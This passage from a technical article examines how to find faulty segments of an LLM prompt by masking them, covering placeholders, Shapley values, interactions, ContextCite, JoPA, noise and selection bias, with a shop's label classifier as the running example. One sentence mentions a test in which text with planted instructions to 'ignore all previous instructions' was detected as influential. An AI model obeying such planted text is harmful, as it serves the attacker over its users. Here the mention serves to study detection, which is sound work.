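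*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a more recent study of model internals, adds that a fixed replacement removes more information in some cases than in others. In Gemma-2-9B, replacing one component's value with zero or its average weakened the component's signal more on some prompts than on others. A text placeholder might also affect some of the shop's messages more than others, and an average over the error set would hide the difference.

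Li and Janson's remedy does not work for prompts. It replaces a component's value with the best constant, which removes information because that value normally varies with the input. The refund rule is already the same for every message. Since they measure loss against the full model's own predictions, the best constant replacement for the rule would be the rule itself, and the rule's importance would always be zero. Their distinction between losing information and adding false information still applies to prompts, but there is no comparable way to calculate how much of a score comes from each.

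### When masking changes the task

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, give an example of a problem that no choice of placeholder would fix. They tested whether language models can predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. In one prompt, Kalinda and her mother are working on a 360-piece puzzle. Kalinda places 4 pieces a minute, her mother places half as many, and the question is how many hours they will need. Together they place 6 pieces a minute, so the answer is 1 hour. The prompt ends with a request for a smaller number than the calculation gives. Despite this request, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 1 in all five runs.

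The researchers then removed each of three components and ran the model five more times:

| Component removed | Answers | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the puzzle and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 20% |
| Requirement to answer in hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 100% |
| Request for a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0% |

The problem can't be solved without the quantities. Zeng and colleagues say that the model fell back on small, generic numbers of hours, and four times out of five the number happened to be 1. Counting only the changed answers understates how much the quantities matter. The unchanged answers come from guessing at an incomplete question, so they don't show that the model had been ignoring the quantities.

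Removing the unit also changed the task, but here the effect was large. The four answers of 60 are correct in minutes. Counting them as errors would show that the score depends on the requirement to answer in hours, but not whether the model can do the arithmetic.

The shop has the same problem when it masks its output format. If the model then replies to the customer and happens to use the word "delivery", a lenient checking program might count the error as repaired.

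For segments that define the task, altering the content is more informative than masking it. Changing 360 pieces to 720 should change the answer from 1 hour to 2. If the model still answered 1, that would be good evidence that it was ignoring the size of the puzzle. Li and Janson swap names on the same principle. Someone must work out the expected answer for each altered version, and it is hard to see what the equivalent would be for an instruction such as "be concise".

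### Checking a score against other placeholders

The most practical check is to mask every segment in several different ways. Suppose the shop tries three placeholders on its five errors, with these results:

| Segment | Deleted | Replaced by dots | Replaced by "This part is left blank." |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (role) | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| B (refund rule) | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| C (example) | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
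| D (output format) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The refund rule has the lowest score in every column, so it ranks first as a suspected cause whichever placeholder is used. The order of the role and the example does depend on the placeholder. Deletion makes the example look worse than the role, dots make the role look worse, and the bland sentence doesn't separate either from the output format. The shop should therefore report only that masking the refund rule repairs the most errors, and leave the other three parts unranked. Testing all three placeholders takes 60 masked runs instead of 20.

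Results that agree across placeholders can still be misleading if the placeholders share a fault. None of the three puts an instruction where the refund rule was, between the role and the example. If the model needs some instruction there to recognise the task, all three will produce the same false result. Placeholders that differ in kind give a stronger test than three strings of punctuation. With long prompts, strictly requiring agreement may also leave few comparisons to report.

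Filler of the same length as the segment keeps the rest of the prompt in the same position, but it introduces a long run of identical tokens. Matching the length exactly also requires the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Leap did not have access to the tokenizers of closed models, so for those its library uses GPT-2's tokenizer instead, and its token counts can be wrong.

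The shop could also estimate the placeholder's own effect by masking an irrelevant sentence. It might add "The shop's logo is green." to the prompt, rerun the full prompt to get a new error set, and mask that sentence in the same way as the others. If this repaired one error in five, the placeholder alone would seem to contribute −0.2, and subtracting that would change the refund rule's score from −0.6 to −0.4. Repeated masks of irrelevant sentences can also serve as placebos for measuring random variation.

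The subtraction assumes that a placeholder has the same effect wherever it stands, which may be false. For example, a blank in place of the output format could suggest a form to fill in, which a blank in place of the logo sentence would not. The control sentence should at least be about as long as the segment under test, because the bias depends strongly on the amount of masked text. It must also be irrelevant, and the only direct evidence for that is that the model's answers stay the same with and without it.

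HAPO relies on a single "neutral arm", so its scores have no such check. The edits that Chen and colleagues test afterwards contain no placeholder, but a biased placeholder could still determine which four segments get edited.

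## Segments that repeat or depend on each other

Even with a perfectly neutral placeholder, an occlusion score can mislead, because it comes from masking one segment while all the others stay in the prompt. This leave-one-out measure describes a segment well only if the segment's effect doesn't depend on the rest of the prompt. In long prompts it often does, and Xu and colleagues name "overlapping or conflicting sections" as a reason such prompts are hard to debug. Repetition can hide a fault from the scores, and a conflict between two rules can make one fault count twice.

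### A repeated rule and a clash

Suppose the shop's false rule about gift cards appears twice in the prompt, once in the list of rules and once in a note that a colleague added at the end. The rule makes the model answer "delivery" instead of "billing". If the program masks one copy, the model follows the other and makes the same mistake. Both copies therefore score 0, like segments with no effect, and neither passes the but-for test. Masking both would correct the answer, but a program that masks one segment at a time never masks both.

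Editing one segment at a time has the same problem. HAPO drops any candidate edit that doesn't improve accuracy, and deleting one copy of the rule doesn't improve it while the other copy remains. Even if HAPO happened to select the right segment, it could still discard the edit that was needed.

Now suppose that the prompt has these two rules instead:

- **Payments:** "Any message that mentions a payment fits 'billing'."
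- **Double labels:** "If a message fits two labels, answer 'other'."

A customer writes, "I paid for express shipping, but my parcel is late." The shop wants the label "delivery", but the model answers "other" because the message fits both "delivery" and "billing". Only "delivery" fits if the payment rule is masked. If the rule on double labels is masked instead, the model has to choose one label and picks "delivery", because the late parcel is the main complaint. Masking either rule fixes the error, so both score −1, even though changing just one would be enough. A developer who rewrote both might damage a rule that is needed for other messages.

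### Shapley values

Economists have a standard way to divide a joint result among those who produced it. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for games in which players cooperate. Applied to a prompt, a segment's Shapley value is the average change in loss from masking it, taken over all the orders in which a program could mask the segments one after another. If *J<sub>S</sub>* is the average loss on the error set with every segment in the set *S* masked, and the prompt has *K* segments, the Shapley value of segment *k* is

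$$\phi_k = \sum_{S \,\subseteq\, \{1,\dots,K\}\setminus\{k\}} \frac{|S|!\,(K-|S|-1)!}{K!}\,\big[J_{S\cup\{k\}} - J_S\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in *S* come before *k*. When *S* is empty, the bracket is the ordinary occlusion score, and its weight is 1/*K*. With two segments, the Shapley value is therefore the average of the occlusion score and the effect of masking the segment when the other is already masked.

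The error from the repeated rule disappears once the program has masked both copies, while the error from the clash disappears as soon as it masks either rule. Masking a given segment repairs the error in half of the orders, so the segment's Shapley value is −½ in both examples. The table adds a third situation, in which two unrelated false rules cause one error each. The loss with the full prompt is 1 in all three situations.

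| Situation | Loss with either segment masked | Loss with both masked | Occlusion scores | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same false rule twice | 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −½ and −½ |
| Two clashing rules | 0 | 0 | −1 and −1 | −½ and −½ |
| Two unrelated false rules | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 and −0.5 | −½ and −½ |

Shapley values always add up to the total change from masking everything, which is −1 in each row. The occlusion scores add up to 0 for the repeated rule and −2 for the clash. Shapley values also treat identical segments alike. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* requires this of any reasonable attribution method for teams of AI agents. In that 2026 paper, leave-one-out scores collapse once every agent has an identical clone, because the clone can do the removed agent's work.

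But the Shapley values in the table are all the same, even though each row needs a different repair. The shop has to correct both copies of the repeated rule, either one of the clashing rules, and both of the unrelated rules. An optimizer given only the Shapley values could identify the segments involved but not how many to change.

They also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation needs the loss for every subset of segments, and *K* segments have 2<sup>*K*</sup> subsets, which is 16 for four segments, 1,024 for ten and 1,048,576 for twenty. With twenty segments and five errors, the program would make about 5.2 million runs, compared with 100 for the occlusion scores. Sampling random orders takes far fewer runs. With 100 random orders, the whole calculation takes about 10,000 runs, and the estimate for one copy of the repeated rule has a standard error of about 0.05. However, many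 of those runs mask most of the prompt, so any bias from the placeholder has a larger effect.

### Telling repetition from a clash

Masking pairs separates the three situations. The interaction of segments *j* and *k* is the effect of masking both minus the sum of their separate effects:

$$I_{jk} = J_{\{j,k\}} - J_{\{j\}} - J_{\{k\}} + J_{\varnothing}$$

The interaction is −1 for the repeated rule, +1 for the clash and 0 for the unrelated rules. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* similarly divides interactions into AND interactions, which need every part to be present, and OR interactions, which need only one. The clash is an AND interaction and the repeated rule is an OR interaction. According to the paper, only a small number of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible interactions among *n* words have much effect on the output, so a program could ignore nearly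 all of them if it could identify the few that matter.

Finding a clash between two segments takes no extra runs. If masking either the payment rule or the rule on double labels repairs the same message, the error must have depended on both. To detect this, the program only has to keep the result for each message instead of averaging immediately. Masking one segment at a time doesn't reveal repetition, because the other copy can still cause the error, so pairs are most worth testing on errors that no single masking repaired. Ten segments form 45 pairs, so testing every pair on two such errors takes 90 runs. This would still miss a rule that appeared three times, which would require testing 120 groups of three.

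The shop could also look for repeated text first and mask all copies as one segment. This takes almost no extra work, but it finds only copies that look alike. It would miss an example that implies the same false rule by labeling a gift card message "delivery."

Another test is to keep one suspected segment and mask the others, leaving the role and the output format in place. A single copy of the gift card rule still produces the error this way, but neither of the clashing rules does. The attribution method TracLLM uses both kinds of test. It measures the effect of removing a passage and the effect of adding it to a prompt with no other passages, doubles the removal effect, and uses the larger result as the passage's score. This detects repeated passages, but the score doesn't show which test produced it.

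Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, measured how far the two tests can diverge. They gave models cybersecurity questions along with several relevant passages. With Qwen3-32B, the passage that one method ranked highest recovered 57% of the full text's accuracy gain on its own. Removing it from the full text lost only 7% of that gain, since other passages could mostly replace it. They had retrieved all the passages for the same question, so heavy overlap was to be expected. Separate rules in a prompt would probably overlap less.

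Researchers find the same pattern in other settings. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) examines components inside GPT-2 small as it completes a sentence about an event that lasted from one year to another. Disabling one component lowered the model's preference for later years by 0.374 and disabling another lowered it by 0.517, but disabling both lowered it by 1.107, about 0.22 more than the sum. In models that combine several kinds of input, such as text and images, *Feature-level Interaction Explanations in Multimodal Transformers* (2026) reports that masking pairs of features chosen for their interaction hurt performance more than masking random pairs from the same group of important features, a difference that measuring each feature's importance separately had not captured.

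### Fitting a line to random maskings

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, avoid both single maskings and the full set of subsets. Their method finds which sentences in a supplied text led a model to write a particular statement. A program draws random maskings in which each sentence has an even chance of staying, and records the probability *p* that the model gives to its original statement each time. It then fits a linear model:

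$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} \approx b + \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_k v_k$$

Here *v<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if sentence *k* is present and 0 if not, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w<sub>k</sub>* is the sentence's score. The log odds on the left can take any value, so they suit a linear model better than a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1.

The program fits the weights with LASSO, a kind of regression that sets small weights to exactly zero. It needs fewer runs because most statements depend on only a few sentences. If *k* of the *d* sentences matter, the number of maskings needed grows roughly as *k* log *d*, so doubling the length of the text adds few maskings. In one example, 32 maskings were enough for a text of 98 sentences, while leave-one-out would need 98. Across three benchmarks and two models, 32 maskings did at least as well as leave-one-out on the researchers' measures.

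Another test used text with hostile instructions planted in it, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This task resembles searching for a bad rule in a prompt, but it is fairly easy because the fault is in one place and has a large effect.

If the method used the loss instead of the log odds, it would detect the gift card rule. The model always makes the error when a given copy of the rule is present, and makes it 50% of the time when that copy is absent, because the other copy is present in half of those cases. The fitted weight for each copy is the difference, ½, and each of the clashing rules also gets ½. For two segments, these weights are the same size as the Shapley values.

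The two measures differ when there are more copies. If the rule appears five times, each copy has a Shapley value of size 1/5 but a fitted weight of size 1/16, because the other four copies are all absent in just one masking out of 16. LASSO might then set all five weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues write that the linear assumption may fail when many sources contain the same information, since only removing all of them would change the response.

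They recommend setting aside some of the maskings to check the linear model's predictions, and the direction of its errors would help the shop tell repetition from a clash. For the full prompt, the model predicts a loss of 1.25 with the repeated rule and 0.75 with the clash, while the true loss is 1 in both cases. An overestimate therefore suggests repetition, and an underestimate suggests a clash. The pattern would be harder to see with noisy answers and many segments, but checking for it requires no additional runs.

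### Searching for joint causes

Chang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *JoPA*, search directly for a group of words that matter together. Their example is the prompt "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". Removing either "doctor" or "patient" changes the story little, because the model can infer each from the other. A method that removes one word at a time would therefore rank "his" as the most important word.

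JoPA looks for the *k* tokens whose joint removal lowers the probability of the original response the most. It works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient once, to estimate how strongly each token affects the response.
2. Mask the *k* tokens with the largest gradients.
3. Pick one masked and one unmasked token at random, favouring those with large gradients, and swap them.
4. Keep the swap if it makes the original response less probable, and repeat.

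On news articles, masking the three tokens JoPA chose reduced the probability of a Llama 2 model's original response to about 60% of its original value. Masking three tokens chosen one at a time reduced it to 91%, and masking three random tokens reduced it to 94%. The gap was much smaller with another model, Vicuna, at 32% against 38%. JoPA took about 15 seconds per prompt, while the software that chose tokens one at a time took 20 to 30 minutes.

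An optimizer could use the same search to look for the group of segments whose masking lowers the loss most. With *k* set to 2, it could find both copies of the gift card rule. In the clash, though, masking one rule already removes the error, so the other place in the group could go to any harmless segment. The program would still have to mask each member of the group separately to distinguish the two cases. The gradient may also be unreliable for repeated text, because it measures the effect of changing one token slightly while the rest stay in place, and that effect may be close to zero for each copy. The random swaps could help the search recover from a bad start, but they don't guarantee that it will.

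### Faster leave-one-out scores

Other researchers keep the leave-one-out score but compute it with less computation. *AttriBoT* (2024) replaces the large model with a smaller one, among other shortcuts, and finds that smaller substitutes give less faithful scores. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) prove that a program can estimate every leave-one-out value with a number of model calls that doesn't depend on prompt length.

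The method gives each segment a masking level that can take any value from 0, where the segment is fully present, to 1, where the model's attention to it is zero. The effect of raising one segment's level from 0 to 1 is a sum of terms called a Taylor series. The first term comes from the gradient, and later terms correct it because the effect isn't linear. Computing all the later terms separately would be too slow, so the program changes all the levels at once in random directions and estimates each segment's effect from the combined results. Where the estimates look least reliable, it masks the segment and runs the model normally.

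To reach an error proportional to ε, the method needs a number of calls proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

or one call per segment if that is fewer. Leaving aside the constant, this is about 15 for an ε of 0.1 and 215 for 0.01. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee rests on an assumption they call stability, which requires the later terms of the series to shrink fast enough.

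Their experiment used a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and a prompt of 12 short news items, one of which contained the answer to a question. The terms shrank over the four orders measured, as stability requires. They describe the test as "extremely minimal" and note that masking all 12 items one by one might have been quicker. The method also needs gradients and control over the model's attention, so it can't be used with most commercial services.

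The saving could be large for a long document with hundreds of parts. However, a faster algorithm would still give each copy of the repeated gift card rule a score of zero, because that is its true leave-one-out value.

### Scoring what a segment adds to the rest

Repetition is the main subject of Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*. Their concern is the opposite of the shop's. They worry that an explanation will give repeated text too much credit and create the impression that several independent sources agreed. Their score, RISE, measures what each unit *C<sub>i</sub>* of a prompt reveals about the output *T* that the other units don't already reveal:

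$$\text{RISE}(C_i) = \frac{I(C_i;\, T \mid C_{\setminus i})}{\sum_j I(C_j;\, T \mid C_{\setminus j}) + \varepsilon}$$

*I* is conditional mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another when the rest is already known. ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Sengupta and colleagues illustrate the idea with someone asking the way to a café. A says to turn left, B repeats the advice, and C says to turn right. The person turns left. Sengupta and colleagues want most of the credit to go to A and almost none to B, who added nothing new. But the formula doesn't depend on who spoke first. Given B's advice, A's adds nothing either, and under a corollary in the paper, exact duplicates both receive zero. This conflicts with a proposition a few lines later that adding redundant text leaves the scores of the original units unchanged, because A's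 score is positive before B speaks and zero afterwards.

For someone looking for faults, the corollary matters more than the café example, because both copies of the false gift card rule would score zero, as they do under leave-one-out. In one of the paper's tests, on GPT-2, RISE's figures match leave-one-out's to every printed digit, so the two methods were probably computing the same thing there. In a separate test with duplicated text, RISE split credit among the copies less than a removal-based method did (0.50 against 0.73), but more than a method based on the model's attention (0.29).

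RISE could be more useful if what varies were chosen carefully. Mutual information is only defined for things that can differ, and the shop's prompt is the same for every message. If a program masked each copy of the rule independently at random, the copies would no longer always match. Each copy would then carry half a bit of information about whether the error occurs. Each of the clashing rules would carry the same amount, so the score, like Shapley values, could not distinguish the two situations.

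### Why leave-one-out can still do well

The best answer to these concerns is a direct comparison by Xu and colleagues, who used several attribution methods to shorten prompts for 12 tasks, including school mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. Each task had 20 examples for training and up to 100 for testing. Their tool, ProCut, scored the segments of each prompt, kept the highest-scoring ones, and measured how well GPT-4.1 mini performed on the shortened prompt. They repeated every setting five times.

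| How the program chose segments | 25% kept | 50% kept | 75% kept | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.104 | 0.359 | 0.567 | 0.343 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.570 | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.748 |
| Shapley values | 0.575 | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.752 |
| Trying every subset | 0.567 | 0.847 | 0.834 | 0.749 |

Leave-one-out averaged 0.748, Shapley values 0.752, and a linear model fitted to random maskings 0.748. Trying every subset gave 0.749, so the differences are presumably noise. On this evidence, a developer has no reason to spend extra computation on Shapley values. The full prompts scored 0.817, slightly below the versions that kept half or three quarters of the segments.

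The prompts were short, however, and their parts served different purposes. Xu and colleagues built each prompt from at most four of five segment types: a role, an instruction to think step by step, worked examples, a supporting text, and the question itself. The question had by far the highest attributions, between 0.52 and 1.00, while those of the role and the step-by-step instruction stayed between -0.04 and 0.04. Any sensible method will rank the question first, and no other segment can replace it. Four segments also have only 16 subsets, so a method has few chances to make mistakes.

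A prompt that several teams have extended for years is a harder test. If it states a useful rule twice, leave-one-out gives both copies a score near zero, and a pruning program may delete both. Shapley values would divide the rule's benefit between the copies, making that less likely. Xu and colleagues shortened two real prompts at LinkedIn. One went from over 2,200 tokens to about 300 with slightly better results on 46 examples, which shows that pruning can work on long prompts. But they report those results only for ProCut as a whole, not separately for leave-one-out and Shapley values. All these figures also concern which segments help overall performance, which is a different task from finding the segments that cause errors.

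### What the model already knows

Some segments repeat something the model learned in training, so the other copy is in its weights and not visible in the prompt. Xu and colleagues suggest that the role and the step-by-step instruction had so little effect because recent models may have already absorbed such advice. A model that has absorbed an instruction can still follow it when the instruction is masked.

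Trinh and colleagues tested the effect of such knowledge by training a copy of each of three open models on a collection of cybersecurity texts. The copies clearly learned the material. Without any passages to consult, accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama 3 8B and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers then paired each of 1,987 questions with six passages in shuffled order, three from the training texts and three from a collection not used in this training.

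Four attribution methods were applied to the original models and the trained copies. ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM all depend on how the response's probability changes when text is removed. TokenShapley instead compares the model's internal representations of the passages and the response.

The rankings changed considerably after training. Agreement between the original model and its trained copy was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings) that gives most weight to the top places. Scores from the three removal-based methods also shifted downwards, while those from TokenShapley hardly changed. One would expect this if the weights now held a second copy of some passages. But training can change a model in other ways, so part of the change in rankings may be unrelated to the passages' content.

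Trinh and colleagues also tested whether the scores could identify passages the model had already learned. The best result was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.50. This result matters less because none of the methods was designed for this, and the researchers had to devise their own rules for turning scores into labels.

Whether a low score for a fact the model already knows is a mistake depends on what the score is meant to measure. Trinh and colleagues distinguish the contribution of a text from the contribution of the knowledge in it, and they want a score that stays the same whether or not the model has learned the fact elsewhere. But if a developer only wants to know what would happen if a sentence were deleted, the low leave-one-out score is correct, because deleting the sentence would not change the model's output.

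That answer is less helpful when the sentence is false. Suppose the shop switches to a model trained on old customer service records, from when gift cards came by post. The prompt now contains the false rule only once, but the model already associates gift cards with delivery. Masking the rule leaves the error in place, so the rule scores 0. Masking pairs doesn't help either, because it doesn't remove what the model learned in training.

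A model's own earlier words can also act as a hidden copy of a masked segment. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe a response that gives a man's year of birth and then his age. If a program masks the year in the source text but keeps the response fixed, the model can still work out the age from the year in the response, so the source gets a low score for the age. The same thing can happen when a program computes cross-entropy on a long worked solution, because the early lines may supply the information in the masked segment.

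The shop can replace the gift card rule instead of masking it, for example with "Problems with gift cards are 'billing'", and run the message again. If the model now answers "billing", the rule was worth editing despite its score of 0. If it still answers "delivery", what it learned in training outweighs the prompt on this point, and the shop will need a more forceful instruction, a few examples or a different model.

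## Noise, and smoothing across iterations

At the temperature of 1.0 that Chen and colleagues used, a model often answers the same prompt differently from run to run, contrary to the assumption in most of the examples so far. If a program compares a masked run with a stored failure, it will attribute any chance correction to the mask. HAPO keeps a running average of each segment's scores over successive rounds, which could reduce this noise, but averaging removes only some kinds of error.

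### Errors that disappear on their own

Suppose the shop tests its prompt on 100 messages. The model has an 80% chance of labeling each of 60 messages correctly, and it always mislabels the other 40. In a single run it gets about 12 of the 60 wrong, so the error set has about 52 messages. If the shop reruns the same prompt on these 52, the model will label about 9.6 of the 12 correctly. The average loss falls from 1 to about 0.82 with no change to the prompt, so masking a segment that has no effect gives a score of about −0.18.

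Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The 12 unstable messages entered the error set because the model was unlucky on them, and bad luck doesn't carry over to the next run. If message *i* has a probability *q<sub>i</sub>* of failing, the expected score of a mask with no effect is approximately

$$s_{\text{no effect}} \approx -\frac{\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}{\sum_i q_i}$$

This is zero if every message always fails or always succeeds. A score over the whole dataset doesn't have the bias, because reruns break as many answers as they repair. The model got 48 of the 60 unstable messages right the first time, and about 20% of those, which is again 9.6, will fail on the next run.

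The bias can make a useful segment look harmful. Suppose that masking the example about the broken parcel lowers the model's success rate on the 60 unstable messages from 80% to 50%. The model then gets 6 of the 12 unstable errors right, so the example scores −0.12 and looks like a minor fault, even though masking it would reduce the number of correct labels over all 100 messages from 48 to 30.

The shop can remove the bias by running the full prompt again on the error set and subtracting the new loss instead of the stored one. The full prompt and a mask with no effect then both have an expected loss of 0.82, so the mask's expected score is 0. The example about the parcel gets +0.07, which has the right sign. One rerun can be used to score every segment, but noise in its loss shifts all the scores together, so averaging several reruns is better.

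Another option is to keep only the errors that occur in two runs in a row. About 42 messages would meet this condition, and fewer than 5% of them would be labeled correctly in a third run. But the shop would then ignore most of the intermittent errors, which make up nearly a quarter of the wrong labels in any one run.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured how often failures disappear by themselves. They studied AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps, doing back-office jobs for a simulated online retailer. When an agent failed, another model picked one step and proposed a different action. A program restored the retailer's records to their state before that step, carried out the new action and let the agent continue five times. It also replayed the agent's original action from the same point, again with five continuations, and subtracted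 the success rate:

$$\text{effect of the new action} = \frac{n_{\text{new}} - n_{\text{original}}}{5}$$

Here *n*<sub>new</sub> is the number of continuations, out of five, that succeeded after the new action, and *n*<sub>original</sub> is the number, out of five, that succeeded after the original action. Replaying the original action from a random step succeeded 27.7% of the time, although all of these runs had failed before. After the subtraction, the measured effect of keeping the original action was −0.6 percentage points, or practically zero.

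The rate was this high even though Canale and Soulis had screened out unstable failures. They had the agents attempt 124 failed tasks twice more and kept the 78 in which the agent failed at least once again. The other 46 apparently succeeded both times. They then replayed each run from just before its first irreversible action, such as a refund, and kept the 62 failures in which the agent rarely recovered. The success rate from that point averaged only 3.5%. Some of the gap between 3.5% and 27.7% may come from selecting runs that did badly in these replays, but the starting point probably matters too. A baseline should therefore start from the same point in the run as the change being tested.

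Canale and Soulis also cite a dataset in which unguided reruns fixed only 6.90% of agent failures. Rates vary so much that the shop would have to measure its own.

### Placebo masks

Rerunning the full prompt measures how much the output varies by chance alone. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) does the same for agents by resampling one decision from the unchanged model to see how much the outcome varies. A placebo mask puts a placeholder over text that should not matter, such as the shop's sentence about its green logo. It measures chance plus any effect of the placeholder itself, so it is the fairer comparison for a real mask.

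*Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), a study of agents that carry out security tasks, used a carefully matched placebo. When an agent seemed stuck, the researchers sent it either a message with helpful information or a placebo message without any. The two messages had the same number of bytes and lines, and the researchers fixed their wording before the formal runs. They started each pair of runs from the same conditions and compared the results with an exact McNemar test.

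This test ignores the pairs in which both versions succeeded or both failed, and checks whether the remaining pairs favour one version by more than coin tosses would. If a real mask alone repairs eight of the shop's messages and the placebo alone repairs two, a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance 11% of the time. With five errors, even if the real mask repairs all five and the placebo none, a split that uneven would occur by chance 6.25% of the time, so an error set of five can never meet the usual 5% standard.

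### How few errors HAPO works with

HAPO's error sets are often smaller than that. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), BBH has up to 250 questions per subtask, and a table in *Lion* (2023) lists 250 for most subtasks. Chen and colleagues' 3% sample of a 250-question task contains seven or eight questions. The smallest task, on a table of penguins, has 146 questions, so its sample would contain four. The average of eight or nine per branch is a little higher because two tasks have three versions of 250 questions each.

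GPT-4o answered 77.5% of BBH correctly with the plain instruction to think step by step. At that rate, it would make about two errors on eight questions, and with two errors a segment's right-or-wrong score can only be 0, −0.5 or −1. If all the questions were equally hard, 13% of such samples would contain no errors. In the fourth round on the date-reasoning task, HAPO's prompt scored 96.00. If that was roughly its accuracy, eight questions would contain no errors 72% of the time. When there are no errors, the formula divides by zero, and Chen and colleagues don't say what the program does in that case.

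The shop's original test had five errors, and masking the refund rule repaired three of them. Suppose each error has an 18% chance of disappearing on a rerun, as in the larger example, and the shop tries ten placebo masks. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one placebo repairs three or more errors is about 38%, so the rule's score of −0.6 would be weak evidence against it.

However, the results may not be independent. In the larger example, the 18% is an average over messages that the model never gets right and unstable messages that it usually gets right. About 8% of random sets of five errors include three or more unstable messages. Nearly every placebo would repair several errors in such a set, and no placebo could repair three in any other set. The chance of a misleading −0.6 is therefore 8% rather than 38%, but when it happens, it affects all the segments at once.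 The shop can detect this by trying the placebos on the same five errors as the real masks. A noise level measured on other messages would not reveal it.

### Running each prompt several times

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) cites a study in which testing each item once missed 42% of the items whose results had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of the unchanged ones as changed.

Zeng and colleagues made five runs for each removed component, as in the jigsaw puzzle example. That is enough to detect a component whose removal changes the answer every time, but too few to detect small differences. If a model gives its usual answer 80% of the time whether or not a component is present, the change rate measured over five runs will still be 40% or more about a quarter of the time. When Zeng and colleagues varied the number of runs, one model's overall score hardly changed, but that score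 averages over many prompts, so errors in individual labels could cancel out.

Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, used more runs and stricter rules. They trained a model to predict, from a single response, how much removing each part of a prompt would reduce the chance of getting the same answer. For training data, they ran the original prompt and each shortened version ten times each, at a temperature of 0.6. They required at least five runs with a readable answer, and kept a prompt only if the original answer appeared in at least 70% of its ten runs.

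The 70% rule reduces noise but introduces a selection effect. An answer that the model gives half the time has a 17% chance of passing. If it passes and the same ten runs also serve as the baseline, as they seem to, removing an irrelevant segment will appear to lower the answer's rate by at least 20 percentage points on average. A second set of ten runs would give an unbiased baseline. When used to find faults, the rule would also exclude any error that occurs less than about two-thirds of the time, but a shop would want to know about a wrong label that appears 40% of the time.

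With a limited budget, the shop must choose between testing more errors and testing the same errors more often. If *B* is the variance between errors in their chance of repair, *W* is the average variance from run to run, and *R* is the number of runs per error, the standard error of the repair rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{B + W/R}{|E|}}$$

For a placebo mask in the larger example, *B* is 0.114 and *W* is 0.037.

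| Errors tested | Runs per error | Total masked runs | Standard error of the repair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.15 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.05 |

Running the same five errors ten times hardly helps, because the main uncertainty is whether those five are typical. Repetition is still the right choice if the shop wants to know what went wrong with five particular messages. It also helps more when the shop compares a real mask with a placebo on the same errors, because much of the variation between errors then cancels out.

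### Choosing the most extreme score

An optimizer picks the segments with the most extreme scores, which are also the scores most likely to be partly due to luck. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use a standard result about the largest of several random draws from a bell curve. On average, the largest of 4 draws is 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 16 is 1.77 above. With five errors and a standard error of 0.17, the lowest-scoring of 16 harmless segments would be about 0.3 below the others' average if their scores were independent. Scores that can take six values fit a bell curve only roughly, but the problem clearly gets worse as a prompt gets longer.

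Hu and Tang studied the same effect in choosing between whole prompts. In each round, language models wrote four revisions of their own instructions, and the program kept the best revision if it scored higher than the current version. Hu and Tang also tested the prompts on 600 questions not used for selection. With 16 selection questions, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on those 16 than on the 600 unused questions. With 256 selection questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

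GEPA, an established optimizer that revises prompts by examining their failures, had the same problem. By its own scores on 16 validation questions, it gained 18.8 points on sorting banking queries and 38.8 on classifying questions, but the real gains were 1.2 and 19.2. GEPA's real gains were no larger with 256 validation questions, so the small set exaggerated its progress without clearly damaging the search, perhaps because each test took less compute and GEPA could try many more prompts. Another optimizer, MIPROv2, did benefit from the larger set, gaining 11.4 points on question classification, compared with 5.8 with the smaller set.

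Chen and colleagues tested HAPO's final prompts on held-out questions, so their published accuracies aren't inflated in this way. The gains HAPO measures during optimization probably are, because it compares 20 edits on a development set that may be very small. Hu and Tang recommend scoring the first prompt and the current one on 64 questions never used for selection. In their runs with 16 selection questions, this removed the average bias and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7.

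### What a moving average does

HAPO carries part of each segment's score over from round to round. If *x<sub>t</sub>* is the segment's unsmoothed score in round *t*, the program multiplies the previous smoothed score by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds (1 − λ)*x<sub>t</sub>*. Writing out all the rounds gives

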